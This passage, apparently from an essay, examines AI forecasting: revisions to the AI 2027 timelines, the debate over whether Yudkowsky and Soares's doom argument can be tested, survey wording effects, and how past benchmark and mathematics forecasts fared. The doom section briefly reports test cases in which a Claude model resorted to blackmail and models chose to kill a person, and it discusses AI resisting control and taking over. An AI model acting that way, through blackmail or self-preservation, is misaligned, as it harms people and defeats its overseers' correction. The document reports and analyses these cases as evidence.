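The speed of work inside AI companies is a better candidate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a simple model of "coding uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was an uplift of 2, and he thought the amount above 1 was doubling every five months. He thought an uplift of about 20 would correspond to an "Automated Coder", AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For uplift to reach 20, the amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the model's date for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

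The same assumptions give an uplift of 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. A forecast that uplift will level off at 3 could therefore be tested against the model's within months, but the two sides would first have to agree on how to measure uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. METR measured 1.04 to 1.2, and thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

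Companies' forecasts can be hard to judge even when they name an early date. Anthropic predicted AGI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to clearly refute this by the middle of that year. But some of Anthropic's statements seemed to imply a probability above 50% and others didn't, so it is unclear how much a miss should count against the company. Outsiders might also have to wait for the evidence if a company keeps its most powerful AI internal.

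### When a date moves

Critics of "AI 2027" have often accused the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, of postponing the date. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its members' past forecasts. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 in April 2025. Both medians then moved later for about a year, before the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier again.

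| Forecast made in | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

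In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Some of the apparent delay in 2025 was a misunderstanding. The Guardian and other newspapers compared the authors' original most likely year, 2027, with their later medians. The authors' most likely year and median had differed from the start. On publication, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. It also said that the team had kept 2027 partly because changing it would be annoying.

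The event being forecast has changed as well as the date. In November 2020, Kokotajlo forecast the date of a "point of no return", and in November 2023 he forecast when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. AI Futures Project puts both in one series with his forecasts of AGI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, from an AI system with a given ability being developed to everyone on Earth dying.

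A forecaster can keep moving their median later in good faith, as Priya's case shows. Her probability for a fixed date is a better check. She starts with a 50% chance of AGI within the first five years, including a 13% chance that it arrives in the first year. If it arrives that year, her probability rises to 100%, and if it doesn't, her probability falls to 43%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results still average 50%. If someone's probability for a fixed date drifts the same way however the news turns out, they are not updating on the news.

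Another useful test is whether the opposite evidence would have moved the forecast the other way. The AI Futures Project mostly seems to have revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In April 2026, the group moved its dates earlier after METR's data showed the length of tasks AI can complete doubling about every four months, faster than the group had assumed.

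One change Kokotajlo made that April is harder to assess. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. He cut the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He may well have been right, but the change did not follow from any measurement, and a forecaster who adjusts the threshold after seeing a new model can defend almost any predicted date.

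The November revision followed a surprise that counted against the group's model. Even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times by then. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged this and looked for the mistake, but reached no firm conclusion. They got one of their new estimates for the superhuman researcher, February 2027, by rerunning the old model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. Those futures were rare, so this estimate depends on a part of the model that nobody has had much chance to check. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

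These forecasts also assume that companies don't deliberately slow down. This condition is reasonable, since the group is calling for a slowdown and one shouldn't count as a failed prediction. But if 2027 passes without the predicted events, people could argue about whether a company's extra safety testing was a slowdown, unless the group says beforehand how long a delay would count.

A forecaster protects a claim from testing by changing the event, threshold or conditions only after a miss and staying just as confident. Dated predictions make this harder. "AI 2027" contained many, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later raising this to about 75%. Forecasters need not become more confident with every revision, though. The AI Futures Project told a reader that uncertainty should shrink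 on average as data arrive, but can grow if timelines lengthen, because the remaining probability spreads over more years.

### Whether stories of doom can be tested

The complaint about untestable claims is most serious for forecasts of extinction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make it against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on Mechanize's website. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI trained with anything like today's methods will have preferences alien to ours and, once it is powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

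Barnett and his co-authors ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of hostile superintelligence predicts about existing AI systems. They don't require proof that such a superintelligence already exists, but they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about current systems. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easy it would be to make them friendly, yet always found that new evidence fitted their theory.

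Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals, since its makers trained it to seem friendly and many goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same could be said of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

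The book's online appendix does offer evidence, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and models that chose to kill a person in an invented test scenario. Barnett and colleagues object that blackmail and self-preservation are human vices, not alien ones. Mathematically, if bad behaviour counts in the theory's favour, good behaviour must count against it, though it may count for less. Suppose the theory gives such incidents a 60% chance and its rival gives them 30%. Seeing them doubles the odds of the theory, while not seeing them would have multiplied the odds by 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57.

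Defenders of the pessimists have replied that evidence can only test a theory against a rival that makes different predictions. Pessimists did make testable predictions that differed from those of people who thought AI would stay a passive tool. But optimists who also expect very capable, independent AI predict almost the same events as pessimists until close to the end, so their forecast is just as hard to test. Critics answer that the two sides are not equal, because a theory that rules out some observation can be proved wrong, unlike one that is compatible with everything.

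Both points are sound. One concerns whether any observation could contradict a claim, and the other concerns whether the available observations favour it over a particular rival. A policymaker choosing between two forecasts mostly needs to know which one the available observations favour. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but great confidence in it is hard to justify. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts Yudkowsky's probability of doom, roughly 95% to 100%, with John Graunt's estimate in 1662 that 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six. Anyone with the same parish records could redo Graunt's calculation, but nobody can do that for Yudkowsky's figure or for a sceptic's 0.1%.

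The two sides do disagree about something observable. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, and they compare its position to Microsoft's. Companies would find and fix problems during this period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think that safety methods developed on weak AI must work the first time on AI that could take over. The optimists' case will get stronger if fixes keep working as AI improves during the middle period, and weaker if the same problems return with each more powerful model. But the pessimists' central claim is about the final step to AI that could take over, and if they are right, no one will survive to check the forecast.

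### Sceptics who move the goal

Sceptics can protect their claims in the same way, by deciding after each advance that this ability was never the important one. They have had many recent chances to do so, since most of the forecasts Todd scored underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

Tadepalli's careful sceptical argument in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell a fair objection from a way of avoiding the evidence. He largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic, then became uneasy about the conclusions people drew from them. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually dispute the next step, from a superhuman researcher to AI that matches top experts at everything, because they think AI will need slow-to-collect data from other fields. METR's report does not address that step, so Tadepalli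 concludes that it gives them no reason to change their minds about it.

He is right about that step, but METR's evidence should usually still change a sceptic's overall forecast. Suppose a sceptic sees a 20% chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance that AI matching all experts will follow by the same date. The chance of both is 4%. If METR's evidence raises the first figure to 50%, the chance of both rises to 10%, even though the sceptic's view of the disputed step hasn't changed. The forecast could stay the same only if the sceptic was already certain that the superhuman researcher would arrive by then.

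A sceptic can reasonably decide that a test measured less than people thought, just as Kokotajlo can reasonably decide that his threshold was too high. Either revision is more convincing if the person said beforehand what would count as evidence. For example, a sceptic who thinks a shortage of outside data is the obstacle could say how many years they expect it to delay an AI that already does research better than people, and which jobs they expect to be automated last.

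### Always 25 years away

An older argument is that all timelines are suspect because forecasters have supposedly always predicted that AI was comfortably far off. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions and found that the most common ones put AI 15 to 25 years away. They also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

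The conclusion about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how a spreadsheet was constructed and read, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Sotala (2016) explained there that he had coded the data in one way and that the paper included a misunderstanding of what the data meant. Grace could find the error only because the two had made their data public.

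Selection may partly explain why the predictions cluster, which that error doesn't explain. People seldom write books to say that nothing exciting will happen for a long time. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* describes a quick comparison in which surveys gave dates 0 to 23 years later than public statements by similar people. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, fewer than a fifth expected human-level AI within 20 years.

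Repeating "in 25 years" isn't necessarily foolish. Sam would do it every year until AGI arrived. If he had started in 1956, he would have given a 14% chance to seventy years passing without AGI, so its absence would be unlucky but far from enough to refute his forecast. The predicted date also hasn't stayed the same distance away. In surveys of AI researchers, the date with an even chance was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

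### One event, two dates

Those surveys contain the clearest case of wording creating disagreement. In 2023, the forecast dates were 2047 for machines being able to do every task and 2116 for every occupation. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the two dates were more than sixty years apart in all three surveys.

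Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may not have considered physical work until they read the word "occupations". Some may also have forecast when employers would use the machines, although both questions asked only about what was feasible.

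Researchers also answered in two formats. Half received fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others received fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40, and gave a probability for each. Adamczewski shows the answers before any curve-fitting.

| Event | Median number of years until a 50% chance | Median probability for a fixed number of years |
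|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

For tasks, changing only the question format doubles the predicted wait from 20 years to 40. Grace and colleagues find a similar gap in their fitted results, 17 years versus 34, and weight the formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. Wording can matter even more for tiny probabilities. In a 2023 survey from the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

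Adamczewski's reanalysis combines the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, which gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2073. He also replaced the curves AI Impacts had fitted, which could match only two of a researcher's three answers exactly and in one case turned a 90% chance into 99.98%. The new curves barely changed the combined result. Using the median probability instead of the average changed it much more, but he has very little confidence that this is an improvement. Neither figure describes every researcher when their answers differ widely. For example, if three researchers answer 1%, 5% and 90%, the average is 32% and the median is 5%.

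Pooling makes sense if the two questions describe the same event. If they don't, the pooled date of 2073 applies to neither. The practical argument for pooling is that readers will pick one date as the headline anyway. Of the 20 articles citing the survey that Adamczewski checked, seven gave a date for full automation, and six of those gave only the earlier date, from the question about tasks. He also notes that one might describe expert opinion as "undefined or unstable" rather than divided, since the answers depend so much on the question. Only 10% of the researchers themselves thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

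Comparisons over time have the same problem. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts about "high-level machine intelligence" in 2012 and 2013 and got a median forecast of 2040. AI Impacts used the same term in 2016 and got 2061. But the 2016 definition required AI to outdo people at every task, while the earlier one required it only to do most professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier. The later date therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become more cautious.

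### Settling a forecast by vote

Organisers can avoid some arguments over definitions by letting people decide later whether an event has happened. LEAP does this with its question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. No statistic measures "rapid progress", so the panellists will vote at the end of 2030 on which description fits best, and they are forecasting the result of that vote. The organisers can then reward accuracy on a question that would otherwise have no answer.

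The average expert's 23% for rapid progress was a forecast of its share of this vote, though the Forecasting Research Institute first misreported it as a probability and then corrected the error. Experts can expect the same vote share but disagree widely about the chance of winning. For example, three invented experts might all expect "rapid" to get about 23% of the vote on average. The first is sure that exactly 23% of panellists will choose it, so she gives it no chance of winning. The second sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The third sees a 69% chance that it will narrowly win a three-way split with just over a third of the votes, and otherwise expects it to get none.

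The question can also confuse respondents. Someone who thinks there is a 51% chance that every panellist will choose "rapid" and a 49% chance that none will could answer 51% (the average) or 100% (the most likely result). To learn how likely experts think rapid progress is, the institute would need to ask separately for the probability that most panellists will choose "rapid".

Votes have other risks. Panellists vote on questions they have forecast themselves, so some may be tempted to vote for the result they predicted. Members also leave, and if those who lose interest mainly find AI unimpressive, the remaining voters will be more likely to see rapid progress. A separate jury would reduce both problems, but it would still have to interpret the descriptions, which people already read very differently. When the first results came out in 2025, one critic thought the slow scenario described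 something close to AGI, while others thought AI had already achieved what the scenario described.

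## What past forecasts got right and wrong

Many forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue can now be checked against the actual figures, without relying on anyone's opinion. Most of them underestimated what AI would be able to do. Forecasts that AI would so far have little effect on economic growth or employment have held up better.

### The tournament of 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, including four about how fast AI would improve. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the progress that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

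| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than a single outcome would that the experts understood AI better. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, greatly overstates that evidence because it treats the outcomes as independent.

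On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' figure was almost twice the superforecasters'. Specialists therefore expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to be the field that moved quickly.

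Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. However, individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

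Short-run accuracy was unrelated to participants' estimates of long-term risk, so neither the worried nor the unworried can cite a better record. The organisers had hoped it would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it was always a fairly weak test, because skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen reveals little about how well someone judges the danger from superhuman AI. More AI questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

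Like the tournament's participants, most experts were surprised by progress in language models in 2022 and 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. But AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had predicted dates for 32 milestones, and in 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged those predictions "just right" overall. By then AI could write high school essays but still couldn't fold laundry. Predictions can look accurate on average even if some abilities arrive much earlier than expected and others much later.

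### Forecasts for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI, in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most worked in AI or had studied it, usually for five years or less. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave such AI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

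Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. Revenue here is annualised, which means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Question | Starting value given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
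| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because two opposite errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high. The combined median's accuracy may therefore overstate how well any individual respondent understood the benchmark.

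The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date ($6.4 billion would have been more accurate), and many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained it, compared with about 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified.

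On questions about society, respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there was. They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

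Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either group's timelines.

People on all sides are often overconfident in their forecasts. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them, so it was clear even before the result was known that many of these readers were overconfident.

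### Forecasts for 2026

Progress then exceeded the forecasts by much more. Todd, a LEAP panelist, compared his own and other people's forecasts with events up to October 2026. His forecasts for the two benchmarks in this table were higher than most people's.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
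| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 to 3.5 hours by end of 2026 (LEAP group medians) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

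Todd attributes his early errors partly to misreading benchmark scores. When a score grows by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles every six months takes two years to go from 2% to 32%, then gains another 32 points in the next six months. Someone who counts percentage points will see two years of slow progress and expect it to stay slow. Todd had also guessed that progress would fall between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but it stayed on the faster one.

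The heads of AI companies have predicted progress too early, but not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months has usually taken between six and 18. They have therefore been better guides to recent progress than superforecasters, despite their interest in making AI sound impressive. Todd's one forecast that may prove too high is that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026.

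"AI 2027" has fared better than most forecasts, although it is a story about one possible future. Progress on most benchmarks has been slower than it predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo's latest estimate puts the pace at 75% of the scenario's, so a year of the story takes 16 months. If the pace had stayed at their earlier estimate of 65%, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Revenue, however, has grown faster than in the story. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. If METR's estimate is right, AI is also speeding up research more than the scenario predicted. Both are among the things that matter most to the scenario's argument.

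The 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" predicted that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's major predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that models with freely available weights would fall away.

Sceptics have also had to revise their views quickly. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he no longer thinks so. On 20 August 2026, a bot was leading a major Metaculus tournament.

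### Mathematics

The largest error shared by all the groups was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. AI solved such a problem in September 2026. A researcher who gave the median answer and assumed the chance was the same every year, as Priya and Sam did for AGI, would have put the chance of a solution that soon at only about 4%.

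LEAP's experts were less sceptical, but they disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues report a median estimate of 60% for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, with the middle half of answers between 30% and 81%. Mathematicians who used AI could be just as cautious. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a guide to using AI in research, called the resolution of major conjectures by AI "a distant prospect".

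Nine months after that guide appeared, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) correctly bet that progress was not about to level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people couldn't dismiss afterwards as easier than they had looked.

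On 28 August 2026, OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they solved it within 88 hours by proving that the equations can break down. Scientific American noted that only one of the seven Millennium problems had been solved before. Kakaes points out in *Transformation* that a long programme of human research had prepared the way, and two mathematicians were working on a rival proof. One could therefore have argued that this problem was unusually close to being solved.

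That argument became harder to make in November, when one of the same two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. Within a day, several independent programs had checked every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

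Even after Navier–Stokes was solved, most forecasters didn't expect another Millennium problem to be solved so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A single miss on a 10% forecast is weak evidence of bad forecasting, but a long run of misses in the same direction is much harder to attribute to bad luck.

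#### Why so many people were wrong

Some of the forecasts were low because of how the question resolves. LEAP counts a Millennium problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognizes the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule led him to give only a 2% chance for 2027. His forecast will almost certainly score well, even though AI solved a problem in 2026. The one earlier prize took seven years from publication to recognition. If Navier–Stokes takes as long, LEAP's question for 2030 will also resolve as "no".

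A two-year wait can't explain an answer of 2054, though, or why a quarter of LEAP's experts gave a chance of 30% or less for 2040. People probably judged how hard these problems would be for AI by how hard they had been for humans. Mayland noted that the problems were about 100 years old on average and that mathematicians had solved only one since the prizes began in 2000. These figures are a sensible starting point, but they describe people working without AI.

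He also warned himself against this bias, because tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa, which researchers call Moravec's paradox. He forecast 40% for 2030, about twice the median of either the experts or the other superforecasters. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced him most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and press reports later suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the problem and almost right about the date, but wrong about the company.

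Todd gave a 7% chance to AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected AI to be much better at answering hard questions with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, than at finding something new. It is still better at the former, but by less than he expected. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an overview of AI in mathematics, infers from benchmark scores that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. But of 49 open problems that Epoch AI had collected, only ten had been solved by the autumn of 2026, five by AI alone and five by people working with it.

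| How important mathematicians considered the problem | Solved | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

People working with AI have solved one of the three potential breakthroughs, but AI has solved only two of the 18 middling problems, with or without human help. The sample is tiny, but it shows no sign that AI solves the least important problems first and the most important last. Anyone who waits for modest results before expecting major ones may therefore get little warning.

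### Growth and jobs

Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who expected the same, finds that they were right. Official statistics since his review fit that judgement, except possibly for US growth in the third quarter. The government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in November 2026, put that growth at an annual rate of 4.3%. That is well above the 2.5% average that economists forecast for 2025 to 2029, but one quarter's growth is weak evidence about a five-year average.

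Spending on AI helped raise the figure, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside it makes anyone more productive. Any growth from using AI has so far been less visible. If businesses were already getting much more done because of AI, output per hour should be rising unusually fast, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found in November that it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

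These forecasts were easier to get right than the ones about benchmarks. Suppose AI already added half a percentage point to yearly growth, about seven times Acemoglu's estimate. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave growth forecasts with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a half-point effect would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. A forecast of "no large effect" is therefore correct whether AI does nothing for productivity or already adds a fair amount.

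The same revenue figures for AI companies can support opposite expectations. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US GDP. An economist can reasonably call that small. But revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, and if it kept growing at that rate from July 2026, it would pass $2 trillion in two years and $10 trillion in three. No industry has ever grown like that, and customers would need to find the money to pay for it. The disagreement is about when growth will slow, and an accurate forecast of current revenue doesn't settle it.

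### Why the record has not ended the dispute

People who expected AI to improve quickly were right, and people who expected the economy to change slowly have been right so far. Each camp was right about the subject it cares about most, but this is weaker evidence for choosing between them than it seems. "AI 2027" allowed for an ordinary economy at this stage, and "AI as Normal Technology" is compatible with remarkable results in mathematics.

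People disagreed in the same way about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams thinks he could be right, but also that the ability to prove theorems may not carry over to less abstract work. AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Whether the ability carries over matters far more to a forecast of AI's impact than the proof, and we can't determine that from mathematics scores.

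Forecasts of catastrophe depend even less on short-run results. For example, suppose a sceptic gives superhuman AI a 40% chance of arriving this century and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, while a worried person gives 80% and 20%. Their forecasts of catastrophe are 0.4% and 16%. After a series of impressive results, both raise the chance of arrival to 95%, which brings their forecasts of catastrophe to about 1% and 19%. They now agree on how likely superhuman AI is to arrive, but their forecasts of catastrophe are further apart in percentage points, because the results gave them no evidence about whether it would cause one. This may be why accuracy in the tournament was unrelated to views on extinction.

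Agreement between groups also doesn't show that either is right. When LEAP asked for the chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, the experts' median was 20.4% and the superforecasters' was 20.5%, despite the groups' very different backgrounds. If the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the Navier–Stokes proof in time, a forecast of 20% will get a Brier score of 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 for an uninformed forecast of 50%.

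Averaging removes the errors that people make independently but not the ones they make together. Suppose every forecast is off by a shared error b, plus a personal error that is zero on average and has variance s². The expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is

b² + s²/n

If forecasters share a bias (b) of 20 percentage points, and their individual errors vary independently around it with a standard deviation (s) of 20 points, one forecaster has an expected squared error of 800. Averaging 100 forecasts reduces this to 404, but adding more forecasters can't bring it below 400. The spread of their answers can be used to estimate s but not b. If s were 2 points instead, the forecasters would closely agree but would still be about 20 points off.

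Experts and superforecasters had the same evidence of slow human progress on these problems, and many gave it similar weight. The few whose forecasts were closer to the outcome had mostly put more trust in the people building the systems, whose views others discounted. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast that AI would soon make this kind of progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", and most of the experts' forecasts at the time were closer to Marcus's view than to Schmidt's.

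## What the disagreement reveals about evidence, groups and incentives

An official who can't judge the technical arguments about AI can still learn something from disagreement among informed people. Suppose the official had asked two of LEAP's experts in 2025 for the chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and they had answered 30% and 81%, the 25th and 75th percentiles of the experts' answers. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would average 0.26 if AI succeeded and 0.37 if it didn't. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would score 0.25 either way, which is better than both averages. The official would therefore know that at least one of the two experts would score badly, but not which one or why they disagreed.

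There are at least four possible causes, and several could operate at once. Each predicts something different:

| Possible cause | What an observer should see |
|---|---|
| Thin evidence | Each person is unsure, and people converge as data arrive |
| Unequal information | Insiders forecast differently from outsiders, and disclosure narrows the gap |
| Group membership | Opinions cluster by community, and people follow their peers |
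| Interests | Forecasts follow money, career or reputation |

### Thin evidence

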